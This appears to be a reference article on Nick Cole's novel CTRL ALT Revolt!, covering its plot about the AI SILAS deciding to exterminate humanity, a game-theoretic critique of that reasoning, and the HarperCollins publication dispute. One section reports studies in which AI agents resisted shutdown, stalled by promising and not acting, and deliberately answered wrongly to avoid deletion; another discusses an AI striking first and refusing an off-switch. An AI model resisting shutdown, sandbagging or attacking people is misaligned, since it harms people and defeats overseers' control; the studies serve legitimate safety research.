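# Nick Cole's CTRL ALT Revolt!: the AI that decides to destroy humanity, and the dispute over the book's publication

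## The author, the setting and the plot

*CTRL ALT Revolt!* is a science fiction novel that the American writer Nick Cole self-published in February 2016. Its villain, SILAS, is a self-aware artificial intelligence that lives unnoticed on the internet and decides to wipe out humanity after watching a reality show star have an abortion. The book owes much of its fame to a dispute over its publication. Cole says that his publisher at the time, HarperCollins's science fiction and fantasy imprint Harper Voyager, dropped the book because of the chapter in which SILAS makes this decision. Castalia House, a small press, later also published the novel. It won a prize at the first Dragon Awards, which the Dragon Con convention gives by open online vote.

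### Cole and *Soda Pop Soldier*

Cole served in the US Army and then became an actor in Southern California. According to the author biography on Goodreads' *CTRL ALT Revolt!* page, he auditioned for commercials and sitcoms and often played a guard to the king of Spain in *Don Carlo* at the Los Angeles Opera. His first success as a writer was *The Old Man and the Wasteland* (2011, according to Goodreads), a post-apocalyptic novel that became an Amazon bestseller. In LitRPG Reads' *Author Interview with Nick Cole*, he said that with this book he stopped "trying to be an absurdist" and turned to science fiction proper. He seems to have kept a taste for absurd humour, since Kurt Vonnegut and Joseph Heller head the list of favourite authors he gave in the same interview, and *CTRL ALT Revolt!* is full of jokes about television, brands and famous people.

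Harper Voyager published *Soda Pop Soldier* in 2014. Its hero, PerfectQuestion, plays video games for a living. He fights for ColaCorp in WarWorld, an online combat sport in which corporations field armies to win real-world advertising space. According to Harper Voyager's description, players short of money can also enter the Black, an illegal tournament that caters to the audience's nastier tastes. PerfectQuestion also plays in a clandestine game, as a samurai named Wu. People outside the games try to dictate how he plays, then try to kill him when he refuses. Publishers Weekly's short, favourable 2014 review praised the book's "stinging dystopian satire". The series was therefore satirical before the second book, though the first book's plot centres on corporations and advertising.

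*CTRL ALT Revolt!* is a prequel to *Soda Pop Soldier*. In a blog post of 9 February 2016, quoted at length in *Buy a Nick Cole Book IMMEDIATELY*, Cole recalls that his editor encouraged him to return to the same world, and that they agreed on a story about how it came to be. That world's history already included a robot revolution that had nearly destroyed the planet, so the new book needed artificial intelligences. Cole wanted them to have a better reason for revolt than the usual contempt for an inferior species. Several readers say they had no trouble following the prequel without having read *Soda Pop Soldier*.

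The description of the novel below comes mostly from Cole's own summary and from reviews. In *Ctrl.Alt.Revolt*, a review for *Sci Phi Journal*, Peter Sean Bradley quotes several passages from the book. The other reviewers mostly paraphrase, and they disagree about some details.

### A society with time to kill

The story takes place in a near future in which many people have little or no work. Bradley writes that government handouts have largely killed the work ethic, though he treats these conditions as background that may explain why games matter so much to everyone. An online network, the Make, connects the world. Wilson Geiger, reviewing the book on Goodreads, writes that game developers have the status of rock stars and that television networks pick up the best players' feeds and turn the players into celebrities. Players can also earn a little money, in "Make Coins". Another Goodreads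 reviewer, Laurel, found the society so controlled and legalistic that its citizens feel alive only inside a game.

How people enter the games is less clear. Bradley could not tell whether the players were in virtual reality or looking at a monitor, and leaned towards the monitor. Nick Sharps, whose review for the website SF Signal also appears on Goodreads, takes virtual reality for granted. The other great entertainment is reality television, and here the satire is of consumerism. *WeddingStar*, by Cole's account the most watched show on the planet, follows brides in a culture that worships possessions. Its star, Cavanaugh, is about to marry Destry, a start-up millionaire who also models for Ralph Lauren. (Bradley gives the title of hottest show to a starship drama broadcast from inside a game, so the ratings are open to dispute.)

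The satire of progressive politics comes mostly in asides. One describes *Columbus*, a film with an all-transgender cast whose hero fails to discover the New World. It wins every award, but almost nobody goes to see it. An organised campaign then takes over Twitter for a day to denounce the people who stayed at home as bigots. This has no effect, because everyone has been called a bigot so often that the word has lost its meaning. Another aside is about a guest star on the starship show, who was once nominated for an Oscar for *Dad's Dress*. In that film, a young conservative businesswoman buries her cross-dressing father in her old prom dress and discovers, in tears, that her politics and her faith are "all appropriately wrong". Cole is mocking a film industry that gives prizes for holding the right opinions, but he uses transgender people as the comic material both times. Mark Daniels,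 a Goodreads reader who enjoyed much of the book, asked why transphobia came up five or six times.

In a passage that Bradley quotes, Ninety-Nine Fishbein, the game designer at the centre of the story, reflects that nobody argues any more and that people repeat to each other what they already believe. At his most cynical, he sees conversation as "a playlet staged by a cult". He keeps this to himself because the wrong opinion can end a career.

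The background that matters most to the plot comes in a speech by a character, evidently a rich game maker, who explains why ordinary people know nothing about war. A self-appointed elite set out to end war by removing the knowledge of how to wage it. Accounts, documents and strategies became very hard to find, and children learned at school age or earlier that only a horrible person would look for them. The speaker noticed this after making a first ten million, while planning a large strategy game about the Second World War. The old printed books still existed, but Amazon sold no digital editions of them and had not announced this.

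The censorship in the speech comes from a dominant shop, without book burning or legislation. The shop declines to stock certain titles, and after a while few people know those titles existed. Caprice Hokstad, another Goodreads reviewer, remembers a broader accusation, that Amazon was systematically removing all military history from circulation. In the slightly narrower version in Bradley's review, the speaker accuses the company of selective banning and applies the charge to flags and anything else the elite disliked.

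### The machines' problem

SILAS has been self-aware for years when the story opens. According to *The Bookwyrm's Review of CTRL\*Alt Revolt by Nick Cole*, SILAS also helps other programs become self-aware. The novel's name for such programs is Thinking Machines, and the group around SILAS is called the Consensus, although its members do not always agree. Sharps singles out BAT, who commands SILAS's military operations and is obsessed with *A Clockwork Orange* and its "ultra-violence".

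After seeing a woman end a pregnancy because it was inconvenient, the machines expect humans to destroy inconvenient machines too, so they plan to strike first.

Benjamin, a reader on Goodreads, says the AI has decided to take out humanity but lacks the information to do it. The Bookwyrm likewise describes a plan to learn how to fight a total war. This handicap is unusual for a machine in this type of story, and the speech about the elites largely explains it. SILAS knows the world through the internet. If the people who run the internet have removed everything about strategy, SILAS cannot learn about strategy there, even though it can read everything online. Bradley calls the speech the reason for everything in the book.

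The machines need something on the campus of WonderSoft, a giant game company, but accounts of what it is differ slightly. Cole refers to a "dirty little secret" that would make it possible to wipe out humanity. The synopsis on BingeBooks' *Ctrl Alt Revolt!* page has the machines trying to crack the "Design Core" of WonderSoft's most secret development project. Rose, on Goodreads, remembers codes locked inside the virtual world. A reviewer on Desertcart, an online shop, writes that Fishbein's own creation holds the key to humanity's existence. These can all be true. Perhaps the codes open the Design Core, and the Core contains the military knowledge that has vanished everywhere else, which a company would have had to collect to build a realistic war game. This is a reconstruction, however, and none of the reviewers spells it out.

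### The first night of the revolt

The attack begins when drones cut off the WonderSoft campus, which Sharps compares to Willy Wonka's chocolate factory for very rich nerds. An army of repurposed robots, including robot wolves, then closes in. Cole describes this part of the book as *Night of the Living Dead* with robots instead of zombies.

Fishbein, known as Fish, is inside. His parents took part in the Occupy movement, the 2011 protests on behalf of "the 99 percent", which is how he got his first name. He has designed a game set on a pirate island, which Sharps compares to *Grand Theft Auto* moved to Somalia. The machines are attacking the buildings around him and are also at work inside his game. He is with Peabody Case, a highly capable assistant, and Rapp, who is dressed as Ash, the hero of the *Evil Dead* horror films, and takes the role unusually far. The Bookwyrm also mentions a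 group of live-action role-players, people who act out a game in costume, who had set out that night to play at *Night of the Living Dead*.

Far from the campus, Mara Bennett is playing *Starfleet Empires*, a multiplayer game closely modelled on *Star Trek*. She is poor, has cerebral palsy, and badly wants a job, but nobody will hire her. Bradley and another reviewer, Tommy Muncie, say she is also blind, and Muncie adds that she can see in the game. Sharps mentions only mild cerebral palsy. Online she is a captain with a gift for tactics. Bradley puts her on the side of the Romulans, the rival empire, while Sharps calls her a decorated starfleet captain. She plays because she can win at it and might earn some Make Coins.

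Her opponent is JasonDare, the actor who plays the captain of the Federation starship *Intrepid* on the hit show made from the game. JasonDare reminds Bradley of William Shatner. The character is smarmy and in love with himself, but during the night he becomes something like the leader he has been pretending to be. Bradley warmed to him as the story went on. Sharps found Mara more sympathetic but thought JasonDare had the most satisfying arc of any character.

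The book moves back and forth between the siege, the pirate island and the space battle. Grant Hubert, an impatient reader on Goodreads, estimated that the virtual battles take up roughly 200 of its 475 pages. They matter to the plot because the machines are trying to reach the Design Core through a battle in the science fiction game as well as through WonderSoft's front gate. Mara and JasonDare believe they are fighting over points, money and fame. Rose estimates that the humans know nothing about the AI for 99 percent of the story, and for most of the book SILAS's advantage over them is that it knows they are at war. According to a second reviewer on Desertcart, the two leads, Fish and Mara, learn of each other only at the very end, and until then only SILAS can see how the pieces connect. The reviewer felt, understandably, that this gives the idea of a superintelligent AI some real meaning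 in the story.

### The ending

Readers reveal only parts of the ending, but these fit together fairly well. The three storylines meet late and hurriedly, and the humans beat the machines. A listener on Audible's *CTRL ALT Revolt!* page reports that Fish sacrifices himself for the others. Hokstad writes that too many of the protagonists die, that one lives, and that the people who saved mankind never get any recognition for it. She does not name the survivor, but it is almost certainly Mara, who has the last scenes to herself and whose story another Audible listener sums up as going from frog to princess. Daniels, who is disabled, objected that the novel, like much other fiction, resolves a disability by repairing the body, which suggests that Mara's reward includes a cure.

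A short epilogue then describes the future. Daniels calls it an "Ayn Randian fantasy land", after the novelist whose books cast industrialists as heroes and governments as villains, and the second Desertcart reviewer remembers a few dry paragraphs about a perfect libertarian society. Hokstad found the ending a little depressing because of the deaths and because she had learned that *Soda Pop Soldier* is set in a post-apocalyptic dystopia, which ruled out the happy ending she had hoped for.

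Cole's stated purpose for the prequel was to explain how the world of *Soda Pop Soldier* came about. In that world, a robot revolution has almost destroyed the planet and corporations fight over advertising space. Neither a single night at WonderSoft, which humanity wins, nor a libertarian paradise explains how that happened. But the synopsis calls the night the first battle of the war between man and machine, so the worst of the destruction may happen between the two books.

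## Why SILAS decides to destroy humanity, and whether the reasoning holds

### The *WeddingStar* episode

The Thinking Machines watch every show that streams on the internet. In the episode of *WeddingStar* that alarms them, Cavanaugh, the bride, becomes pregnant after a hook-up in Las Vegas. She decides to have an abortion so that the pregnancy will not spoil her life or her coming marriage to Destry. In the post reproduced in *Buy a Nick Cole Book IMMEDIATELY*, Cole numbers the conclusions that the machines draw, which run roughly as follows:

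1. When humans decide that something threatens their expectations for their lives, they destroy it.
2. Humans have a long history of war and cannot unite even with members of their own species, so they will see a new, digital form of life as a threat.
3. *WeddingStar* is the most watched show in the world.
4. The machines must therefore "abort" humanity before humans find them inconvenient and do the same to them.

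Cole does not explain why the show's popularity matters. Presumably the machines take its large audience as a sign that Cavanaugh's choice is typical of humans.

Bradley gives a shorter version, in which a species that aborts inconvenient humans will certainly destroy inconvenient machines, and he finds "Nothing illogical" in it. His version also contains the idea that people usually treat their own offspring better than strangers, so a species that does not spare its offspring is unlikely to spare a stranger. This is more persuasive than Cole's list, but it depends more on what one thinks a fetus is.

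Cole wanted a villain with a motive that was easier to understand than those of the machines in *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. He hoped readers would empathise, as far as they could, with machines about to destroy the planet. He aimed for a villain who was "Alan Rickman-deep" rather than the flat action-film kind he imagines John Lithgow voicing.

He also says that the book is not about the abortion debate and that he needed only one chapter to establish the motive. This is believable as an account of the plot, and Bradley agrees that the premise appears only in the first chapter. Still, Cole sums up the idea in his post as machines finding humans dangerous "because we terminate our young", and few supporters of abortion rights would describe abortion that way.

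### Is one show fair evidence about a species?

Reality television is poor evidence of how most people behave. Producers choose people who will hold an audience, and a large audience shows only that many people want to watch Cavanaugh, not that they approve of her. Plenty of viewers enjoy such shows because they look down on the cast. If Bradley is right that the starship drama is the bigger hit, SILAS could use the same method to conclude that humans are brave explorers.

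A single case proves that humans sometimes destroy what is inconvenient, but to predict their own treatment, the machines would need to compare how often humans do this with how often they put up with the inconvenience. The machines have the material for that comparison, since they watch everything, and other programmes would presumably show them people adopting children or nursing stray dogs.

The argument from history is stronger, because humans have repeatedly attacked strangers they feared. But SILAS knows about war only from the internet's censored record, which evidently still shows that wars took place. If the missing material also covered how states deterred one another or negotiated an end to crises, the machines would know that humans fight but not how they often avoid fighting. Cole may not have intended this, but it would explain SILAS's mistake better than bad television does.

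The argument also uses "threat" and "inconvenient" interchangeably. The pregnancy threatens Cavanaugh's plans and, as far as Cole says, nothing more. People are much more willing to tolerate things that upset their plans than things that might kill them. A self-aware program hiding on the internet might be either, but once it attacks, it is clearly a threat to people's lives.

### Does a fetus have to resemble a machine?

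SILAS is predicting what humans will do, and the prediction could be right even if abortion is entirely innocent and a fetus and a self-aware machine differ in moral status. Moral status matters indirectly, through what humans believe about it. If Cavanaugh thinks the fetus is not yet a person, her choice is weak evidence of how she would treat a being she does consider a person. SILAS has more reason to worry if she thinks the fetus is a person and ends the pregnancy anyway. Cole's summary gives her motive but not whether she thinks the fetus is a person.

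People who defend abortion rights can reject the analogy on two grounds. Many hold that a fetus, at least early in pregnancy, has no awareness and no wish to go on living, whereas SILAS has both. Many also base the right on a woman's authority over her own body, which allows her to refuse to carry a pregnancy whatever the fetus's moral status, and SILAS does not depend on anyone's body. Someone who holds either view can consistently support Cavanaugh's decision and oppose deleting a self-aware program.

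People who oppose abortion generally believe that the fetus is a living human being with a right to life, and that others deny this to excuse killing it. They can take SILAS's fear seriously, since a society in which the strong decide who counts might well exclude machines, but they need not accept its prediction. Some would say that human life has special worth because it is human, so the parallel with a program fails. They are also evidence against SILAS's view of the species, because the people the machines plan to kill include a great many who would have urged Cavanaugh to keep the child.

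SILAS had a better reason to fear discovery, one that does not depend on abortion. People delete programs and throw away computers every day without thinking of it as killing. SILAS would have to convince them that it was aware at all, and it might be destroyed before it could.

### Hide, strike or bargain

Even if humans are as dangerous as the machines think, it does not follow that the machines should attack. The obvious alternative is to go on hiding, which SILAS has managed for years. Some invented numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose the chance that humans eventually discover the machines is 0.8, and the chance that they then destroy them is 0.5. Hiding fails when both things happen:

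0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Hiding therefore ends in the machines' destruction 40 percent of the time, so striking first improves their chance of survival only if it fails less than 40 percent of the time. If an attack would fail 60 percent of the time, they are much safer hiding.

On a darker view of humans, in which they would destroy the machines in 90 percent of discoveries, hiding fails 72 percent of the time and even a rather poor plan of attack becomes worth trying. But the *WeddingStar* episode is evidence only of how humans would react to a discovery, not of the machines' chances of winning. When the machines make their decision, they do not yet know how to fight a war, and they lose the first battle.

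The calculation also gives human lives no weight. SILAS chooses to attack rather than hide despite a 39 percent chance of failure, and by the same standard a gain of one percentage point would justify killing everyone. Readers may lose the empathy that Cole hoped for at this point.

The answer changes again if the machines can bargain. Suppose that humans who discover them accept an offer of peace 60 percent of the time and always keep their word, while a refusal leaves the danger at 0.5. The machines now die only if humans discover them, refuse the offer and then destroy them:

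0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

An attack would be the better choice only if it failed less than 16 percent of the time. However, if humans break the agreement and destroy the machines half the time, an accepted offer is exactly as dangerous as a refused one, and the failure rate of hiding goes back to 40 percent. Offering peace makes sense only if the machines have some reason to trust that humans who accept will keep the agreement.

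### Theories of pre-emptive war

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to. Schelling used a simple game to examine whether each side's fear would keep increasing the other's. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks. A side that attacks by surprise scores 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5, while a simultaneous attack leaves both with nothing. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or error.

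With these scores, each side's fear makes war more likely only past a threshold. If the chance of a senseless attack is below 0.5 on both sides, both hold back and fear adds nothing to the danger. If it goes above 0.5 on either side, both attack.

The 0.4 in the worked case would fall below that limit, although Schelling's scores are as invented as the probabilities. The bigger difference is that only one side in the novel is afraid. The humans do not know that SILAS exists, so they cannot be preparing to attack it. SILAS is more like a burglar who shoots the householder in bed because the householder might wake up. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Schelling also points out that duellists who were sure of living long enough to shoot back would gain nothing by shooting first. A program could gain that assurance by hiding enough copies of itself.

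Bargaining can fail even though war is destructive and there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders may not reach one. They have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon illustrates the first reason with Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians thought Japan too weak to dare attack and made no real concessions. The Japanese knew their own strength better, but they could not explain how they planned to win without spoiling the plan. SILAS would have the same trouble, because it cannot negotiate without revealing that it exists, and secrecy is its main military advantage.

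In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this approach to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and the war destroys a fifth of it, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total, so both would do better with an even split. Goldstein still thinks war is a serious possibility, partly because AI is likely to keep getting stronger. Humans could not count on a much stronger AI to honour today's terms, so they might attack while they still had the advantage. The AI could foresee this and strike first. Humans would probably want an off-switch, but an AI that agreed to one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

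This is a much better motive for SILAS than anything Cavanaugh does. It is also a reason to wait, since a growing power improves its odds with every year it stays hidden.

### Experiments on AI models

Two experiments from 2026 relate to parts of the story, though neither tests its argument for a pre-emptive strike. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that can operate software. It ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, for 6,944 runs in all. In each run, a simulated person gives the agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down or pass its work to a replacement. The study checks what the agent does as well as what it writes.

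The agents resisted in 26.4 percent of runs, with rates from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 35 percent of those cases, the agent stalled by promising to take the step and never doing it. In one comparison, agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when it would not.

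The severity of the threat also mattered. In 12 scenarios the team wrote by hand, agents resisted and blocked the outcome in 24 percent of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12 percent when they faced only restrictions. This fits the idea that milder terms give an AI less reason to resist. But agents may resist for reasons other than their own survival. When a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool, they resisted in 64 percent of runs, compared with 51 percent when it would remove the agent itself. The simulated person also stopped replying after handing over the decision, so the agents never faced the objections a real person might raise.

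SILAS forms its opinion of humans from television. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a slightly different effect, whether what a model reads about AI changes how it behaves. They trained four versions of a small language model, changing only the material about AI in the training text. For two versions, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning it served an AI's power or survival against its developers' wishes. Only some of the scenarios matched situations in the added documents.

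| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on those documents even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. But the models were much smaller than current commercial ones, and they only chose between two written options rather than acting in the world. The added documents also mixed science fiction with news articles, research papers and lecture transcripts, so the figures do not show how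 much the fiction contributed.

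## What is known about HarperCollins's refusal

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Cole. In a blog post of 9 February 2016, "Banned by the Publisher", he accused Harper Voyager of trying to suppress the novel because of its ideas. The Bookwyrm dates the book's release to 7 February, so Cole was already selling it and stood to benefit from the attention. This is a reason for caution, but hardly proof that he made anything up. He named his publisher, and he attributed words to an editor and an agent who could have contradicted him.

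### What Cole saw and what his agent told him

Cole's account, as *Buy a Nick Cole Book IMMEDIATELY* reproduces it, has no dates for the quarrel itself, and much of it is second-hand.

| What happened, according to Cole | How he knew |
|---|---|
| He and his editor agreed on a prequel to *Soda Pop Soldier* | He took part |
| He handed in the book and got no editorial notes | First-hand |
| The chapter upset and "deeply offended" the editor | From his agent |
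| Harper Voyager took the book off its schedule | He does not say |
| The editor demanded a change to the chapter | From his agent |
| The chapter would cost him half his audience | From his agent |
| He refused to change it | First-hand |

The most damaging words attributed to the editor reached readers through Cole's agent and then Cole himself. "Deeply offended" may be exactly what the editor said, or it may be the agent's summary of an angry phone call. Cole also adds comments. He explains that a more "socially" acceptable chapter means a more progressive one, and the phrase "greater good", which he puts in quotation marks, seems to be his own mockery.

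Cole stresses that Harper Voyager took the book off the schedule before his agent told him about the demand for a change, and he asks how the publisher could have known how he would answer. But the editor may have made the demand before Cole heard of it, and could have told the agent about the demand and the removal in the same conversation.

Publishers also pull books from production for more ordinary reasons. In the comments under File 770's *Pixel Scroll 2/7/16 The Bold and the Recusable* (2016), a news round-up for science fiction fans, a working author who posts as RedWombat said this had happened to their own books when the edits were going to take a while, and that the delay was the publisher's fault about half the time. RedWombat suspected that Cole was so angry by then that he took a routine step as an insult, but acknowledged that events could have happened exactly as he said.

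Cole describes the demand in two ways. He first says that his editor wanted the chapter changed into something more acceptable, then a few lines later that the publisher wanted it deleted without discussion. A rewrite could have kept the machines' fear of humans and given it another cause, while a deletion would have left SILAS without a motive. In both versions, Harper Voyager would not publish the book unless Cole changed or removed the chapter, and he refused.

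Whether Harper Voyager was entitled to insist depends on a contract that neither side seems to have made public. Cole calls himself a writer with a signed contract. He also says *Soda Pop Soldier* was the last novel he owed under his first contract, which suggests the prequel came under a second. Some commenters at File 770 had assumed HarperCollins held only a right of first refusal, meaning it could look at his next book before other publishers and turn it down.

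According to a post at Mad Genius Club, a group blog by writers, most traditional contracts allow a publisher to stop a book at several stages before an editor approves the manuscript. (The post is probably by the science fiction novelist Brad Torgersen, since a commenter calls its author Brad.) So even if Cole had a contract, it may not have required HarperCollins to publish this book.

### Offence or lost sales?

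The agent also told Cole that the book was "guaranteed to lose fifty percent of [his] audience", which is a commercial reason. Nobody could guarantee that figure, but abortion divides American readers, and an editor without extreme views on the subject could still worry about opening a robot adventure with it.

Cole mentions the warning and then says that the offence mattered more. This is his own judgement, and nothing he reports from the agent shows which reason mattered more to the publisher. He also complains that publishers never worry about losing readers when a book pushes progressive views on religion, gender or sexuality. He names no books, though examples from Harper Voyager's own list would have made this a serious charge of double standards.

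The two motives are hard to separate even in principle. An editor who dislikes a chapter will probably find it easy to believe that readers will dislike it too, and may prefer to give the reason that sounds more professional. A commenter at Mad Genius Club noted that the anti-abortion sentiment in the book belongs to genocidal villains, which usually protects an author from this kind of complaint. The commenter wondered whether the editor objected anyway because the subject was personal, but admitted that this was beyond speculation.

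People who retold the story tended to keep only one of the motives. In The Bookwyrm's version, which doesn't mention offence, the editor wanted a change because the premise would make the book unsellable. The Mad Genius Club post mentions the offence but not the warning about sales. The headline of RedState's *Major Publishing House Drops Successful Author Because A Novel MIGHT Be Pro-Life* (2016), published the day after Cole's post, presents the conditional refusal as a plain dismissal. According to an article at TeleRead, a website about electronic books, the publisher removed the novel without suggesting a change, which contradicts Cole. None of these writers claims to have spoken to anyone involved, so their agreement on the main points does not corroborate his account.

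Others guessed at motives that Cole does not mention. One File 770 commenter read the opening on Amazon, found a spelling mistake in the third line and muddled tenses after that, and concluded that Harper Voyager had turned down a badly written book. A reader of another blog, a few chapters in, wondered whether the editor had also objected to characters who expose the failings of socialism. Either could have played a part. But an editor would normally respond to poor prose with notes on the prose, and Cole says the only demand concerned one chapter.

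### The publisher's silence and an unsigned comment

HarperCollins, the editor and the agent do not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute, even to deny Cole's account. Their silence is weak evidence for either side, because a denial would have prolonged a story that had reached the conservative press within a day, and publishers have good reasons not to discuss their authors' contracts or sales.

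Cole discussed the controversy on the video show Keystroke Medium and returned to the show after the novel won its prize, according to SFFWorld's *LIVE! with Nick Cole (Dragon Con Awards)*. The Federalist (2017) reports his claim that the big publishers would never have taken *Galaxy's Edge*, the successful series he later wrote with Jason Anspach. The claim shows how he had come to see the industry, but it adds no information about what happened in 2016.

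The only detailed alternative to Cole's account is an unsigned comment under the TeleRead article. According to this commenter, Harper Voyager neither dropped Cole nor banned the book. Shops had returned 75 percent of the paperbacks of his previous novel, so the publisher decided to release the new one only digitally, and that release was still scheduled when Cole went public. The commenter says Cole was angry about losing the print edition and called the book "banned" as a marketing ploy.

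This account is commercially plausible. Bookshops can generally return unsold copies for a refund. If a publisher ships 10,000 paperbacks and 75 percent come back, it has sold 2,500 and paid to print the rest. The book in question is presumably *Soda Pop Soldier*, which came out as a trade paperback. Cole cites good reviews as proof of his standing with the publisher, but they would not have prevented returns on that scale.

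This account is poorly sourced. The commenter gave no name and produced no documents, and another reader immediately asked how anyone outside HarperCollins could know the return rate. The commenter had partly answered this by saying that writers with connections at Harper Voyager had asked the publisher whether the story was true. If so, the account is at least second-hand, like the central part of Cole's, but has no named person behind it. The commenter also told doubters to keep watching and scoffed at the idea that Harper Voyager would simply ignore the matter, which it seems to have done.

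The two accounts are more compatible than the commenter allowed. Harper Voyager could have cancelled the paperback because of the returns and also objected to the chapter, and an agent who reported both might have led Cole to think that one had caused the other. But the accounts conflict on the schedule, unless Cole meant the print edition and the commenter meant the digital one. The commenter also doesn't explain the demand to change the chapter. If there was no such demand, then either Cole or his agent invented it, which is a much more serious accusation than exaggerating for publicity.

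At File 770, a commenter called Dann, who found the novel's characters a little like cardboard, defended Cole by appealing to consistency. Dann had read many stories from writers whose publishers had pressed women to use pen names or discouraged characters outside the two usual genders, and had believed them unless there was proof they were lying. Cole was telling a similar story with a different complaint, Dann argued, and people were doing their best to excuse the editor. This is a fair point about the editor's conduct, which Cole's agent was well placed to report. It gives less support to Cole's claims about why HarperCollins acted, since a truthful author can still be wrong about a company's motives.

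### Was it a ban?

Cole calls what happened censorship and a violation of everyone's right to free speech. Robert Zimmerman, a historian of spaceflight, took his side in *Harper Collins bans a sci-fi book because it isn’t sufficiently liberal* on Behind the Black, though in the text he wrote only of "effectively banning". Zimmerman said the story matched his own experience, and that editors had rejected one of his book proposals after another for failing to follow their politics.

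A reader named Jim objected that declining to publish a book is not banning it. He pointed out that Zimmerman had defended Christian caterers who would not serve gay weddings, and said he saw no difference in principle. Zimmerman conceded that HarperCollins had the legal right to reject a book for any reason, but replied that this was not an unsolicited manuscript, because the publisher had a contract with Cole. He said an editor who could not tolerate the chapter should have let another editor take over. He also argued that the cases differed in who was using force, since the couples had gone to court and Cole had walked away.

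The contract matters because a publisher that has commissioned a book owes its author more than it owes a stranger. Zimmerman's argument about force is weaker. HarperCollins did not take Cole to court either, and the only pressure it put on him was declining to print his book. Another reader at Behind the Black gave a better argument that a refusal might amount to a ban, pointing out that an exclusive contract can stop an author from publishing elsewhere. A publisher that rejected a novel but kept the rights could keep it from readers for years. That did not happen here, since Cole had the book on sale before he wrote his post.

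An American Library Association journal separates censorship from restrictions on books that come from editorial, business or social decisions. It lists those restrictions in a news column, *For the Record*, which it created to keep them apart from its "Censorship Dateline". By that usage, Cole's complaint is about access to readers rather than censorship, though it may still be legitimate.

The Mad Genius Club post accepts that an editor can reject a book for almost any reason, but argues that editors should judge the prose and the story, and that politics is a poor basis for buying and selling fiction. Its author is "110% certain" that the editor would have accepted a chapter on a different hot-button topic, or one that handled the same topic in a more comfortable way, and thinks that offending people in Montana or Texas would probably not have bothered her. The post contains no information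 about this editor, so its author relies on a general picture of New York editors with literature degrees. Judging the story apart from its politics is also difficult with *CTRL ALT Revolt!*, because the disputed idea is the villain's motive and therefore part of the story.

PEN America's *Booklash* (2023) offers a rough comparison with later withdrawals. It examined 16 cases between 2021 and 2023 in which authors, publishers or estates withdrew books that people had found offensive. Fewer than half of the books were still on sale, and only four were in print. PEN America recognises that publishers may legally choose what to issue, but holds them to the 1953 Freedom to Read Statement, which HarperCollins signed again in 2023. In a statement about a book deal with the former vice president Mike Pence, it asked for "a very high bar" before publishers reverse a decision under pressure from the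 public or their staff. That standard only partly fits Cole's case. If he had a contract, Harper Voyager was reversing a decision, but the objection came from his own editor, and PEN America wants to protect editors' judgement from outside pressure.

The novelist Joanne Harris described a similar refusal differently from Cole. She turned down a change that a mail-order book club wanted in *A Narrow Door*, and the deal fell through. She told The Independent that both sides had made a choice and that she did not feel "cancelled". She had less at stake than Cole, since the novel was already out and she was losing only an extra edition.

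Cole thanked Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, for saving him from being silenced, although in Cole's novel Amazon makes military history disappear by not selling it. As the novel suggests, a company's refusal begins to work like a ban when readers cannot find the book anywhere else. HarperCollins did not have the power to cut off access in this way in 2016. The TeleRead article notes that Cole used Amazon to get around one of the big publishers days after a group of authors had met to denounce Amazon as a threat to free expression. It also concedes that Amazon's growing share of the market could one day make the same abuse possible there.

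One TeleRead commenter answered that publishers pass on books all the time and that Amazon will stock almost anything because it cares about its cash flow. Another thought Cole had hurt his own case by talking about censorship at all. This commenter argued that, if Cole's account is accurate, the editor behaved unprofessionally by putting personal feelings first and pulling the book before Cole had a chance to respond. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the refusal was censorship, but it does depend on the order of events. If the editor told the agent about the demand and the schedule at the same time, Cole did have a chance to respond, and he refused the demand. A File 770 commenter thought Cole was the one who had been discourteous, because he should have warned the publisher early on that abortion would be in the book.

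## Self-publication, the Castalia House edition, reviews and the Dragon Award

### Release and editions

After refusing to change the chapter, Cole released the novel through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. The Bookwyrm gives the release date as 7 February 2016. This fits Cole's post from two days later, reprinted by the novelist John C. Wright in *Buy a Nick Cole Book IMMEDIATELY*, in which Cole said he had "launched a book this week". The 2015 date in some accounts may come from Goodreads, whose author page *Nick Cole* gives that year. Perhaps somebody created the entry while Harper Voyager still planned to publish the book, but this is a guess.

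The Kindle edition cost 99 cents at launch and the paperback $12.99, according to TeleRead. An audiobook of about ten hours, narrated by Mare Trevathan, followed on 31 March.

Castalia House had become the book's publisher by the summer. The British bookshop Hatchards lists a 394-page Castalia hardback, published on 23 July 2016, at £19.99. Neither Cole nor Castalia seems to have made the terms of their agreement public, so it is unclear whether he received an advance or when the press took over the e-book.

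### Castalia House and the Puppies

Theodore Beale, a far-right activist who writes as Vox Day, founded Castalia House in 2014. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association had expelled him by then, and critics have called him a white supremacist and a misogynist. He also led the Rabid Puppies, one of two campaigns that organised votes for the Hugo Awards, the oldest of the major science fiction prizes.

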